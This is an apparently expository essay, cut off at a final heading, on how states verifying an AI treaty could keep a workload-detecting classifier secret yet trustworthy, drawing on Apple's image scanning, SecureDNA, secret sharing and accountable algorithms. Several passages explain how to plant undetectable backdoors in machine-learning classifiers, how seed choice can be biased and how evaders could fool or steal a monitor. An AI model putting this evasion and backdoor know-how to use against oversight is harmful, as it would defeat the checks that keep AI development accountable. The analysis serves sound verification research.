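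Outsiders took barely two weeks to extract an early version of the fingerprint program that was already in iPhones, Abelson and colleagues report. Within 48 hours of its publication, anonymous programmers had made innocent images whose fingerprints matched those of other images, and had released a tool for making more. The list did not leak, but somebody with the program could still evade it by altering a forbidden image until its fingerprint changed, since the new fingerprint would almost certainly not be on the list.

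A workload classifier is less vulnerable to this attack. An altered image evades detection as soon as its fingerprint differs from the original's, but an operator who can compute the features of a training run still doesn't know how far to change them, or in which direction. The leak is still a reason not to put any secret part of a detector on equipment that the inspected side owns. Apple's second fingerprint program was better protected because it ran only on Apple's servers. Educated Guesswork points out that this program had to stay secret to be useful, and that Apple could have replaced it without changing the software on anyone's phone.

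Secrecy also makes the organisations that compile a list more attractive targets. Abelson and colleagues warn that states would have an enormous incentive to subvert them, and note that American and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG for decades. This Swiss company sold encryption machines to governments outside the two Cold War blocs. If the parties to an agreement bought their classifier from a firm in a neutral country, they would have to consider that precedent.

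Apple replied that it would refuse any government's demand to add other images: "We will not accede to any government's request to expand it" (*Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions*, 2021). Apple also argued that adding an image would achieve nothing on its own, because employees would see that the matching photos did not show abuse. A government would have to coerce the reviewers too. Human review works as a safeguard for photographs, but nobody can tell from looking at thirty seconds of power readings whether a workload classifier's alarm was justified. The nearest equivalent is an inspector with access to the code.

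*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) accepts that scanning on users' devices raises difficult social questions, but argues against critics that the risks are not unprecedented and do not make every such system unwise.

More than 90 civil society organisations signed an open letter against the plan, according to CEPA's *Weighing Child Safety and Privacy*. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, according to a WIRED report reposted on Slashdot. In a letter to a campaign group that wanted the plan revived, Apple (2023) repeated much of its critics' argument, asking how users could know that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to search for political or religious material. Unlike Apple's users, who had not negotiated the system, states would sign an AI agreement voluntarily, but they would have the same question about any hidden detector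 in their data centres.

### Public proof of who approved a hidden list

Cryptography may provide part of the answer. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed additions to systems like Apple's that would let the public check some facts about a list it cannot read. One addition proves that named outside groups approved the list, so users could decide for themselves whether to trust those groups and would not need to rely on an auditor's visit to Apple's offices. The researchers also wrote software for Apple's protocol. The code index Ecosyste.ms labels the software with zero-knowledge proofs and BLS, a type of digital signature that allows many parties' signatures to be combined into a single short one.

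A proof of approval does not show that the approvers were honest. Russia and Belarus could both sign a list of dissidents' photographs, and the proof would still be valid.

Scheffler and colleagues therefore add a way to prove that a particular lawful image is not on the list, and a way to eventually notify users of false matches. A workload classifier could similarly come with proofs that its hidden parameters classify a given recording of honest inference correctly. An inspected state could request these proofs for the programs it most wanted to protect from false alarms. But each proof also reveals how the classifier labels a recording, so a state with unlimited requests would use them to test disguised workloads. The custodian would have to limit the number of proofs or choose the recordings itself.

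### Why nobody can approve a classifier line by line

An expert can look at a photograph and decide whether it belongs on a list, but a branch of a decision tree can't be judged on its own. A branch might compare the spread of the power readings with a threshold and send the window left or right, and nobody can tell whether the threshold is harmless without knowing what the other branches do. The recordings used to train the classifier are easier to approve individually, because the states can rerun each program and confirm that it was training or inference. However, approving the recordings does not guarantee that the classifier has not been rigged.

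Experts can miss a backdoor even in ordinary software. Abelson and colleagues retell a story about Robert Morris, a chief scientist at the US National Security Agency, who was certain the agency could find any backdoor in a program under 10,000 lines long. James Gosler of Sandia, the weapons laboratory that worked on treaty sensors, hid backdoors in a program of less than 3,000 lines, and Morris's best people could not find them.

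*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents a mathematical result, using the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it turn a refusal into an approval by making a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. The program works correctly on ordinary applications, so the bank's tests find nothing.

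One of their constructions works for any classifier. The rigged program treats part of each input as a message and part as a possible digital signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the program reverses its verdict. Only the holder of the secret key can produce valid signatures, so nobody else can find an input on which the rigged program differs from the honest one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography makes the same assumption. But someone reading the program might notice the signature check.

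The other main construction survives a full reading. It applies to a simple neural network that reaches its verdict by taking the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input, the vectors gᵢ and offsets bᵢ are chosen at random before training, and the weights wᵢ are learned from the data. The dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a distribution with a hidden pattern, so that adding a secret vector s to the input changes every gᵢ·x by approximately one half plus a whole number. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), this changes the sign of every term and reverses the verdict.

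Even an examiner who sees the complete network and the training data may be unable to tell the rigged gᵢ from genuinely random numbers. Telling them apart would require solving certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same belief. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another simple network, under a different assumption. In both constructions, the trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers.

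These proofs do not apply directly to the random forest that Rahman and Tajdari built. The backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who reads the whole model are for networks with one hidden layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether they would survive the further training that most networks receive. A cheating operator would also need to make small, controlled changes to noisy telemetry, which is harder than editing a loan application. The inspectors could add random noise to the readings and average several verdicts, which provably removes backdoors that depend on small enough changes. But a maker who knew how much noise to expect could design the backdoor to need larger changes.

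A country would still be unwise to accept a rival's classifier just because its own experts had read it and found nothing wrong. It is safer to control how the classifier is made.

### A random seed from both sides

If both states agree on the training program and the recordings, the main thing left to tamper with is the randomness. A random forest uses random numbers to choose which recordings each tree learns from and which features it considers at each branch. A computer can generate all these numbers from one starting value, the seed, so the states need a seed that neither can choose. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a coin-flipping protocol among several parties, at least one of which is honest.

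With two states, each privately picks a random string of, say, 256 bits and publishes a commitment to it. Once both commitments are public, both states reveal their strings, and each checks the other's string against the published commitment. They then combine the strings bit by bit, writing 0 where the two bits agree and 1 where they differ. If either string was truly random, so is the result, whatever the other state picked.

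Without the commitments, the state that revealed its string last could see the other state's string and choose its own to produce any seed it liked. The commitments prevent this, but the last state to reveal still has a smaller advantage because it learns the seed before its rival does. It can train the classifier privately, test its preferred disguise and, if the disguise fails, claim a technical fault and refuse to reveal its string.

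Suppose one seed in ten produces a forest that fails to detect this disguise. A single honest attempt gives the cheating state a 10% chance of getting such a forest. If the states start again after a refusal, one refusal raises the chance to 19%, and ten refusals raise it to 69%. Refusals would not help the state get an undetectable backdoor of the kind described above, because honest random numbers have a negligible chance of containing the required pattern.

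Cryptographers have proved that two parties cannot fully remove this advantage just by exchanging messages. The agreement could limit it by using the other state's string alone whenever one state refuses to reveal, which would give the refusing state a choice of two seeds at most. But a state that had picked a rigged string would then be tempted to jam its rival's message so that its own string was used alone. The agreement could instead require both states to reveal within an hour and pass the combined string through a calculation that takes a day even on the fastest computers, so that neither would know the seed before the deadline.

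The states must also fix the program, its settings and the recordings before anyone knows the seed, or a state could add a few recordings chosen to work well with it. The same seed must always produce exactly the same trees, so that both states can run the training and compare the results. Rahman and Tajdari's 117 hours of recordings amount to about 14,000 windows, and an ordinary computer can probably train a forest on them within minutes. This makes the check much easier than in the bank's case, where the customer may lack the computing power to repeat the work and would need a computationally demanding proof instead.

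The recordings remain a possible route of attack. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. To install one, the training program must learn the hidden trigger from those examples. A defender with the full model and an equal number of correctly labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without, can run the same program to learn the trigger too. Kaneko tested this on four language models and found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

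This result means that an open program and a joint seed close off at least some routes to a backdoor that nobody can reconstruct. But it does not cover training inputs that an attacker has carefully shaped around a secret key, and it assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger. An inspected state would have none if its rival had planted a backdoor but not yet used it.

### Honest training and secret training

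If both states know the program, the recordings and the seed, both can rebuild the classifier exactly. The procedure that assures them the classifier has not been rigged therefore also gives each of them white-box access to it. Withholding only the seed would help little, because a state could train a hundred forests from its own seeds and look for a way to disguise a workload that evaded nearly all of them.

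The classifier can be both joint and secret only if neither state sees everything that goes into it. The states could train it by secure computation, with each supplying secret recordings and a secret random string. The protocol would combine the strings, train the trees and give each state only a share of the result, so that neither could read the classifier alone. Secure computation would also remove much of the last revealer's advantage, because a state that stopped the protocol would not know what kind of classifier it was rejecting.

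Secure computation is far slower than ordinary computing. If the forest takes a minute to train normally and the protocol is 10,000 times slower, training takes about a week, which an agency could tolerate. Training a large neural network this way could take too long to be practical.

The other possibility is a sealed machine in a neutral data centre. It would train at normal speed, but a backdoor in its hardware could compromise both states. The random number generator would be an obvious place to hide one, since Goldwasser and colleagues needed to corrupt only the randomness. Each state should therefore supply its own secret string, and the machine should combine the two and use no other source of randomness. This would protect against a corrupt generator, but not against backdoors in other parts of the machine.

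Under either method, a state cannot check that its rival's secret recordings are correctly labelled and contain no trigger. As a compromise, the states could openly approve a large common set and each add a limited number of secret examples. Before accepting the classifier, they could test it inside the protocol on agreed recordings of honest work and release only the error rate.

Each state would then know the common set and its own additions, and could train a practice copy of the classifier on them. The main secret left would be its rival's additions, such as recordings of disguises the rival expected it to try. Those additions might let the real classifier catch a disguise that the copy misses, but nobody has tested how much they would help.

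The states could at least find out later whether the training had been done honestly. If they had committed to their strings and recordings at the start, they could reveal everything when they replaced the classifier, rerun the training and compare the resulting trees with the originals. This would discourage a state from supplying false recordings, since its rival would eventually read them. But opening the old recordings would show each state which disguises the other had anticipated, so the next classifier would need new recordings.

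## SecureDNA: a hidden hazard list behind keys held by several parties

SecureDNA, a free service that checks orders for synthetic DNA against a hidden list of hazards, divides the key to its list among several computers, whereas Apple would have held the only key to its own. Laboratories buy synthetic DNA from manufacturers, who could unknowingly supply part of a dangerous organism. The SecureDNA Foundation, based in Zug, Switzerland, launched the service in late 2022. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*. The team includes biologists and cryptographers from the United States, China, Denmark and Israel.

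Most hazards on the list are public knowledge, but a few may be new discoveries that publishing the list would expose. The list also contains altered versions of known hazards, and people who knew which versions it left out could try to order those. The manufacturers' customers have secrets too, because an order may reveal a valuable invention. Similarly, an inspected state would want to keep its telemetry secret, and a custodian would want to keep the detection parameters secret.

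### Splitting a number

SecureDNA splits its key using a method that Adi Shamir, a member of the team, published in 1979. For example, suppose the secret is 6 and the arithmetic is modulo 17, which keeps only the remainder after division by 17. Whoever splits the secret picks a random number, say 4, and draws the line 6 + 4x. At x = 1, 2 and 3, the line's values are 10, 14 and 1 (the remainder of 18), and each of three holders receives one of them as a share.

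Any two holders can rebuild the secret, which is the line's value at x = 0. Between holders 1 and 2 the line rises by 4, from 10 to 14, so its value at x = 0 is 6. Equivalently, the secret is twice holder 1's share minus holder 2's share, or 20 − 14 = 6. Between holders 1 and 3 the line changes by −9 over two steps. Modulo 17, −9 is the same as 8, so the line again rises by 4 per step and starts at 6.

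A single share reveals nothing about the secret, because for each of the seventeen possible secrets, exactly one line passes through both that secret and the holder's share, and the holder can't tell which line is right. The person splitting the secret can require three holders by using a curve with an x² term instead of a line.

A real key is a number of about 76 digits. A workload classifier is a whole file, but its custodians could encrypt it and split only the encryption key.

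The holders can also replace their shares without changing the secret. They add a second line through zero, such as 5x, which turns the shares into 15, 7 and 16. Holders 1 and 2 now calculate 2 × 15 − 7 = 23, which is still 6 modulo 17. No holder needs to know the number 5, because each can contribute a random line through zero, and these lines add up to 5x.

Suppose a spy stole holder 1's old share, 10, and later stole holder 2's new share, 7. The calculation would give 20 − 7 = 13, which is wrong, and the spy could not correct it without knowing how the shares had changed. After refreshing is introduced, a spy must therefore steal two shares within the same period, as long as the holders destroy the old ones.

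If each of three holders has a 2% chance of having its share stolen in any month, a spy has a 79% chance of collecting two shares within five years. Refreshing the shares monthly cuts the chance of collecting two that work together to about 7%. These figures assume that the thefts are independent, and they do not cover a leak of the classifier itself, which only new detection parameters can remedy.

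### Asking about an order without showing it

The manufacturer's computer breaks an order into fragments and uses a public formula to turn each fragment into a number X. It then picks a random number r and sends the servers X^r, a step called blinding. If it sent X itself, the servers' operators could guess likely fragments, apply the same formula and recognise the order.

Each key server raises the blinded number to the power of its own share and sends back the result. The manufacturer combines the replies to get X^(rK), where K is the complete key, then removes r to get X^K. A separate database server stores the hazards encoded under the same key, so it only has to check whether X^K is among them.

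The shares from the earlier example can serve here too, with K = 6. The powers are now taken modulo 103, where the powers of 8 repeat every seventeen steps. Suppose a fragment becomes the number 8:

1. The manufacturer picks r = 2 and sends 8² = 64.
2. Key server 1, whose share is 10, returns 64^10, which is 100 modulo 103.
3. Key server 2, whose share is 14, returns 64^14, which is 23.
4. "Twice the first share minus the second" becomes 100² ÷ 23, which is 81. (Both 100² and 81 × 23 leave a remainder of 9.)
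5. The manufacturer undoes the squaring and gets 9.

Raising 8 to the sixth power directly also gives 9. Neither key server received the 8, and nobody put the 6 back together. Cryptographers call this procedure a distributed oblivious pseudorandom function. It is pseudorandom because its results look random to anyone without the key, oblivious because the servers compute it without seeing the input or the output, and distributed because the key is split among them.

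A dishonest key server could return a wrong number so that a hazard no longer matched the list. Baum, Berlips and colleagues added a check against this in *Efficient Maliciously Secure Oblivious Exponentiations*. The manufacturer includes one extra number in each batch, chosen so that all the correct results multiply to a value it can calculate itself. If the product is wrong, the manufacturer examines each server's replies and repeats the query without the server that caused the error. The protection holds as long as fewer than half of the key servers are corrupt. With five servers, any three can answer a query, so the system still works if two are unavailable.

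| Party | What it can learn | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The order, and which fragments match | The rest of the list, and the key |
| Operator of one key server | How many fragments a manufacturer submits, and when | The fragments, the results and the complete key |
| Operator of the database server | Which encoded fragments match, and whether one comes up again | What the encoded fragments and entries stand for |
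| Curator of the list | Every hazard on it | The orders |

These limits fail if the operators of the database server and enough of the key servers collude, because together they could encode any fragment and check whether it was on the list or in an order.

SecureDNA also depends on the manufacturer being honest. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) points out that a dishonest manufacturer can make whatever it wants, and that a customer who wants to avoid the checks can buy a synthesis machine for less than $50,000. SecureDNA helps companies that want to comply. In an arms control inspection, however, the party that supplies the data is the one suspected of cheating, so the telemetry would have to be signed and the verdict sent to the inspectors.

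### One foundation behind the servers

SecureDNA's designers intended the key servers to create the key jointly, so that nobody would ever have all of it. In the modulo 17 example, three servers could privately choose the lines 2 + x, 1 + x and 3 + 2x. Each would send every other server the value of its line at that server's position. The values at each position add up to the same shares as before, 10, 14 and 1, but no server learns that the sum of the lines is 6 + 4x.

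According to Sherman and colleagues, however, the foundation generates the key and is the system's single root of trust. It also issues the certificates that the computers use to authenticate one another and distributes the software. Splitting the key afterwards protects it from a burglar or a dishonest technician at one site, but not from someone at the foundation who kept a copy or a government that could compel the foundation to hand one over.

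It also matters who runs the servers, because if one organisation runs them all, a court order or a corrupt manager could reach enough of them at once. Sherman and colleagues call the network's operators independent authorities, but Baum and colleagues say that SecureDNA operates the servers itself, and they don't name the countries that host them. An early plan, Secure DNA's *Securing Global Biotechnology*, called for physically secure networks in every major region. On another page, the project suggests keeping the independent parties' servers in vaults near the main DNA factories, acknowledging that an attack on them could otherwise stop production worldwide.

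Generating a key jointly would do less for a workload classifier than it does for SecureDNA. The parties could jointly generate the key that encrypts the finished file, but unless they had also trained the classifier by secure computation, its makers would still know what was in the file.

SecureDNA's users could also reconstruct parts of the list by submitting many guesses. The servers therefore count the fragments each manufacturer has submitted in the past 24 hours, and staff use unpublished software to watch for unusual activity. The curators occasionally choose a new selection of altered hazards and encode the list again. Sherman and colleagues note that this makes it harder to learn which altered versions are listed, but does not protect the entries that stay the same. They also found a weakness in how the system's computers confirmed one another's identity, which the project has since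 fixed.

The SecureDNA team told Sherman and colleagues that keeping the list secret was not very important, since most of the hazards on it are publicly known. Sherman and colleagues disagreed, partly because a much simpler system would do if the list could be public. The choice between public and secret workload classifiers raises a similar question, though a classifier's designers could not argue that evaders already know most of what it contains.

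### Speed and false alarms

The key servers are fast. In tests that Baum and colleagues published in September 2024, five servers, each limited to one processor core, handled 20,000 numbers in about 1.4 seconds. Five thousand numbers took about a third of a second with five servers and 0.57 seconds with twenty. A network delay of a tenth of a second raised the time for five servers to half a second. The check against dishonest servers added almost no measurable time, because it adds only one number to a batch of any size. All the servers were simulated on a single computer.

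SecureDNA's published forecast for false alarms is also very low, at about one harmless order matching the list by chance in 2030, when manufacturers might produce 10^15 base pairs of DNA. The curators keep the number low by removing every entry that also occurs in a public database of harmless sequences. The forecast doesn't include scientists who order a listed sequence for legitimate research. SecureDNA offers them exemptions. A biosafety officer issues a digital certificate that names the permitted sequences, and the customer confirms each order with a one-time code.

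The forecast is hard to test. Baum and colleagues tried the system on 67 million base pairs from manufacturers in the United States, Europe and China, about one fifteen-millionth of the production expected in 2030. Even so, a list of exact entries should produce far fewer false alarms than Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which flagged about 3% of honest windows. Curators can compare an entry with known harmless DNA before adding it, whereas a decision tree has no entries to compare with harmless workloads.

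### IBBIS as custodian

Some biosecurity secrets are held by a single party. In October 2025, a Microsoft-led team (Wittmann et al.) published a study in *Science* on how AI design tools could alter hazards so that screening software would miss them. The full data and methods would help other researchers improve the software, but would also help people evade it.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the solution, a system of tiered access run with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Researchers who want the withheld material apply to IBBIS with their identity, employer and purpose, and experts review the request. More dangerous material is in stricter tiers. Successful applicants sign agreements that include a duty of confidentiality. The arrangement also provides for releasing material that is no longer dangerous and for finding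 a new custodian if IBBIS can't continue.

An AI agency could keep recordings of disguised training in the same way, so that researchers could improve detectors without a public archive that would also help evaders. The provision for a new custodian would also be worth copying, because a treaty body can lose its funding or its members' support while its secrets are still valuable.

But IBBIS protects the material mostly by choosing whom to trust. Its staff can read the material, and each approved researcher who receives a copy is another person who must keep it secret. If twenty researchers had copies and each had a 1% chance of leaking one in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% a year. It would be safer for researchers to send their detectors to the agency, which could run them on the recordings and return only the scores.

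Vetting would also be harder than it is for IBBIS, which may be able to spot a dangerous applicant by a false identity or an implausible purpose. An inspected state could send a real scientist with a sound research plan, who would pass on the recordings after returning home. UNSCOM had this problem with experts it had invited itself.

### Two rival states and an agency

Secret sharing would let an agency guard a classifier without being able to read it. If the United States and China used one classifier for both countries' chips, they could split its key between themselves, or among themselves and an international agency. The number of shares needed to reconstruct the key would determine who could read the classifier and who could block its use.

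| Shares needed | Who can read the classifier by colluding | Who can block its use | Chance that an inspected state obtains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of two (both states) | Both states together | Either state | 10% |
| Two of three (both states and the agency) | Any two | Any two | 19% |
| Three of three (both states and the agency) | Only all three together | Any one | 1% |

The last column assumes that each other holder has an independent 10% chance of losing its share to the inspected state. The 10% figure is invented. Under two-of-three sharing, an inspected state that holds one share needs only one more, from either its rival or the agency, so adding the agency nearly doubles the risk compared with two-of-two. This weakness is easy to miss in the usual description of secret sharing.

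In general, if k of n shares are needed to read the secret, any k holders together can read it and any n − k + 1 can block its use. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so for a fixed number of holders, each extra share that a thief has to steal means one fewer holder is needed to block an inspection.

Under two-of-two sharing, either government can block an inspection by refusing to use its share, because the classifier can't run without both. In a two-of-three arrangement, the agency could break the deadlock by combining its share with the willing state's. But those two could also rebuild the classifier in private, and so could the inspected state working with a dishonest official at the agency.

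Three-of-three sharing keeps the secret best, but it gives a veto to every holder and to anyone who can disable the agency's computers. If one holder's share were destroyed, the other two could not restore it, and the parties would need a new classifier. A backup would prevent this, but it could also be stolen. Under two-of-three sharing, the two remaining holders could issue a replacement share.

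A treaty can make the veto less attractive. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an operator must switch off its chips if the verifiers can't get enough assurance. A state that refused to use its share would then have to shut down its own data centres, which might deter it from blocking a routine check. The deterrent would be weaker if the state expected the check to expose a forbidden run. The treaty would also have to distinguish a refusal from a fault, because a broken computer at the agency should not force a shutdown.

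The United States and China might have reason to collude if other countries relied on the same classifier, because both might prefer to evade it. Under either arrangement that requires two shares, they could read the classifier's secret parameters without anyone else's help. With three-of-three sharing, they would also need the agency's share.

The agency could divide its own share among three officials in different countries, any two of whom could use it together. If each official had a 10% chance of leaking, the chance that the agency's share would leak would fall to 2.8%. Under two-of-three sharing, the inspected state's chance of obtaining the secret parameters would then fall from 19% to about 13%. Most of the remaining risk would come from a leak by the rival government.

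Another option is to give the inspected state no share. There would be a separate classifier for inspecting each state, with one share held by the agency and the other by the inspecting state. The inspected state would then have to obtain both shares, which has a 1% chance on the same assumptions, and it could not block a check. But it would also have no part in guarding the classifier, so it would need some other assurance that its rival had not rigged it.

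### Keeping the classifier split while it runs

All these arrangements protect a classifier only while it is stored. To run it in the ordinary way, the holders must combine enough shares on one machine to decrypt the file, and whoever controls that machine can then copy the classifier.

SecureDNA never has to rebuild its key. Because of how powers work, each server can compute with its own share, and the partial results combine into the right answer. Addition works similarly. If the holders of shares 10, 14 and 1 each add 3, their new shares are 13, 0 and 4, which rebuild the number 9.

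Decision trees depend on comparisons, which holders can't make correctly using their shares separately. Suppose the secret 6 is a threshold, so a reading of 8 should raise an alarm. Holders 1 and 2 would compare 8 with their shares, 10 and 14, and see no alarm, while holder 3 would compare it with 1 and see one. These results are meaningless because each share is a random number unrelated to the size of the secret. The holders have to use secure computation, in which they treat the numbers as strings of bits and exchange messages about them to reveal only the verdict.

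The custodians can't avoid this by turning the classifier into a list, as SecureDNA's curators do with altered hazards. Numbers that are close together don't stay close once encoded. In the modulo 103 example, 8 becomes 9, but its neighbour 9 becomes 64, so the database server can check whether two numbers are equal but not whether they are close. SecureDNA's curators therefore predict which altered versions of a hazard matter and list a selection of them.

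Telemetry can take too many forms to list. Nine readings rounded to ten levels each allow a billion combinations, and 166 features would allow 10^166. Rounding is also unreliable near the boundaries between levels. If noise gave each of nine readings a 5% chance of moving into the next level, two recordings of the same workload would receive the same code only 63% of the time. An evader would only have to shift one reading across a boundary to change the code.

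Cryptographers have designed protocols that evaluate decision trees on hidden data. The amount of computation they need depends on the size of the trees. Suppose each of the 400 trees in a forest like Rahman and Tajdari's has 500 branches. An ordinary computer follows one path through each tree and makes perhaps 8,000 comparisons for a thirty-second window. A straightforward secure computation makes 200,000, because it has to evaluate every branch to avoid revealing the path.

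Comparing two 32-bit numbers takes about 32 elementary steps, each of which combines two hidden bits. A standard method for two parties, the garbled circuit, sends 32 bytes per step, so the comparisons alone would require about 205 megabytes of traffic per window. Hiding which of the 166 features each branch examines would raise this to about 34 gigabytes if the protocol searched all the features at every branch. Specialised protocols can send less data. The states could also reduce traffic by publishing which features the branches use, but publishing them would help evaders.

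The inspected state could reduce the work by calculating the features itself and supplying the results. But it would then have to know the list of features, and the protocol would need to confirm that the results came from genuine telemetry.

At 34 gigabytes per window, the states could not check every window from a site with 100,000 GPUs, but they could check 1,000 randomly chosen windows a day. This would require about 34 terabytes of daily traffic, which a dedicated fibre link could carry. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, a site with no disguised training run would set off about 30 alarms a day. If a disguised run occupied a tenth of the site, about 100 of the checked windows would come from it, and the number of alarms would rise to about 70 even if the classifier recognised only 43% of those windows. The increase would be easy to detect unless some unusual but permitted program also set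 off many alarms.

Adding a third party greatly reduces the data that must be sent. In one well-known method, each of three parties sends one bit per elementary step instead of 32 bytes, so each would send about 130 megabytes per window. But the data stay secret only if no two of the three collude, the same weakness as in two-of-three sharing. An inspected state that had corrupted the agency could read the classifier while it ran. The two-party method reveals nothing to either side alone, but it requires some 250 times as much traffic.

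Both estimates assume that the parties follow the protocol, though they may try to learn what they can from the messages. Protecting against a party that sends false messages would raise both estimates further, probably by several times. SecureDNA gets this protection with little extra work because its servers only raise numbers to powers, and one extra number is enough to check a whole batch of their answers.

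## Accountable algorithms: committing to a hidden rule and proving it was followed

A treaty agency that is allowed to read the inspected state's telemetry can run the classifier on an ordinary computer, without secure computation. But the state cannot read the classifier's rule, so it has only the agency's word that the rule produced the verdict it receives.

Taxpayers are in much the same position. The US Internal Revenue Service looks for signs in tax returns that past audits have linked to evasion, and cheats who knew the signs would avoid them. A taxpayer chosen for an audit may therefore wonder whether the rule picked them or an official did. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that even publishing the rule would not settle this, because the taxpayer could not tell whether the office had used the published rule in their case. They describe how an office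 could keep its rule secret and still show that it had followed it.

"Accountable Algorithms" calls its goal procedural regularity. An office can achieve this even with a bad rule, by fixing the rule before it knows the cases, applying the same rule to everyone, making every decision reproducible, and keeping interested parties from controlling any random choice.

The scheme has four steps:

1. The office writes its rule as a program and publishes a commitment to it, for example in a newspaper, which fixes the date. It also commits to a random seed, from which the program derives its random choices.
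2. It runs the program on each tax return, and publishes commitments to the return and the result.
3. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, return and seed give the committed result.
4. If somebody challenges a decision, a court can order the office to open the commitments, in private if necessary, and check them.

### How a commitment hides and binds

A treaty agency could commit to its detection parameters with the formula

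c = H(r, θ)

Here θ is the file of parameters, r is a long random number used as padding, and H is a cryptographic hash function. A hash function is a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string, typically of 256 bits. The agency publishes c and keeps r and θ secret. To open the commitment, it reveals both, and anyone can apply H to them and compare the result with c.

A commitment is hiding if c reveals nothing about θ. It is binding if the agency cannot find a different pair, r′ and θ′, that produces the same c. Such pairs exist because there are more possible files than 256-bit strings, but finding one would take about 2^128 attempts, or about ten trillion years at 10^18 attempts a second.

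The padding matters most when θ has few possible values. Suppose θ is a threshold with 1,000 possible values, from 0 to 0.999. Without r, the inspected state could apply H to all 1,000 values in a fraction of a second and see which one gives c. If r has 256 random bits, the state would have to search about 10^80 combinations. The agency also needs new padding for each commitment. If it reused r, opening the first commitment would reveal r, and the state could find the next threshold in at most 1,000 attempts.

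Nobody could guess a forest of 400 trees, but the agency should pad that commitment too. Otherwise, a state that had stolen the file could hash it and learn whether the agency was still using it.

### Spot checks that nobody can steer

Random choice makes audits hard for evaders to predict, but it can also hide favouritism. If a program audits one tax return in a hundred at random, any audit could be the result of chance, and an official could rerun the program until it picked an enemy. Kroll and colleagues mention an employee of an American lottery association who installed software on the computer that drew the numbers, then bought winning tickets. They propose building the seed for each random choice from several parts, including a secret value that the office committed to long before, a random value from outsiders, and something fixed about the case, such as a social security number.

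A treaty agency could choose its spot checks in this way. Each month it would pick a secret string s and publish a commitment to it. Each day, outsiders whom both governments accept would announce a random number b. For every chip and every hour, the agency would compute

x = H(s, b, serial number, hour)

The agency would read x as a fraction between 0 and 1 and check the chip if x was below 0.01. The operator could not predict the checks without knowing s. Because the agency would fix s before anyone knew b, it could not steer checks towards a military laboratory unless it colluded with the source of b. At the end of the month, the agency would reveal s and the operator would recompute every selection. The agency would use a new s each month, so revealing the old one would not help the operator predict later checks.

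### One rule for both countries

For verdicts, the agency would publish c where both governments can read it, and every proof would refer to that string. If a window from a Chinese data centre scored 0.4 and the committed threshold was 0.5, the agency could not lower the threshold to 0.3 afterwards to create an alarm. It also could not use 0.3 for China and 0.5 for the United States.

This kind of substitution happens in practice. Many American jurisdictions require certified software in voting machines, but Kroll and colleagues report that officials have often installed uncertified updates under pressure to add functions or fix faults. Requiring each machine to prove its results against a published commitment would expose these substitutions.

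The proof covers only the steps between the input and the verdict, so it doesn't show that the input is genuine. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their design for the US lottery that awards 50,000 visas a year. The operator could enter invented applicants and give any places they won to friends. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) designed a similar system for secret surveillance orders in American courts, and they accept that technology alone cannot force a log to match real events. A treaty agency would need signed telemetry from the chips. The inspected state could commit to that telemetry too, even before anyone had chosen a detector.

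Another limit is that one rule can treat two countries differently. Kroll and colleagues suggest proving, for example, that a credit score would stay the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. The agency could likewise prove that its program never reads the name of the country. But a Huawei chip's telemetry probably looks different from an Nvidia chip's, so the program's results could still depend on a facility's nationality. A rule with a false-alarm rate of 3% on Nvidia chips and 6% on Huawei chips would falsely flag data centres that use Huawei chips twice as often.

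Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, makes this kind of objection to Kroll and colleagues, arguing that technical tools cannot guarantee the absence of bias because it often comes from broader social processes instead of the code. In the example, the cause of the bias might be that the agency had few recordings from Chinese chips, which a commitment would not reveal.

### Opening all but one of twenty detectors

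An inspected state that wants assurance of more than consistency could ask to read some of the agency's detectors. The agency would make N detectors and commit to each. The state would open all but one, chosen at random, and the agency would use the one that stayed sealed.

Rigging a single detector would work only if that detector stayed sealed, which has probability 1/N, or 5% for N = 20. If the agency rigged two or more, the state would certainly open at least one of them. After being caught, the agency could hardly try again the next quarter.

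A maker can hide a backdoor even from someone who reads the finished model, so opening a detector has to include revealing its training recordings and seed, which let the state repeat the training. The two sides should also make the random choice jointly, using the coin-flipping method described earlier, because a state that chose alone and had already stolen one of the twenty detectors would leave that one sealed.

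The drawback is that if all twenty detectors come from the same examples and features, the state can learn a lot about the last from the other nineteen. If the state devised a disguise before the test, the chance that only the sealed detector would catch it is at most 5%, for the same reason that a lone rigged detector has a 5% chance of surviving. A disguise tailored to the nineteen might do somewhat worse against the twentieth. Still, raising N makes rigging harder but also weakens secrecy.

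The agency could instead give each detector its own secret examples. Rahman and Tajdari had twenty families of disguises, so each of twenty detectors would get one family, and the state would learn the other nineteen at every test. With two detectors, the agency would reveal only half of its examples, but a rigged detector would escape inspection half the time. The test seems better suited to sensors and computers, which an inspected state can take apart without learning how to evade the classifier.

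### Proving accuracy without showing the detector

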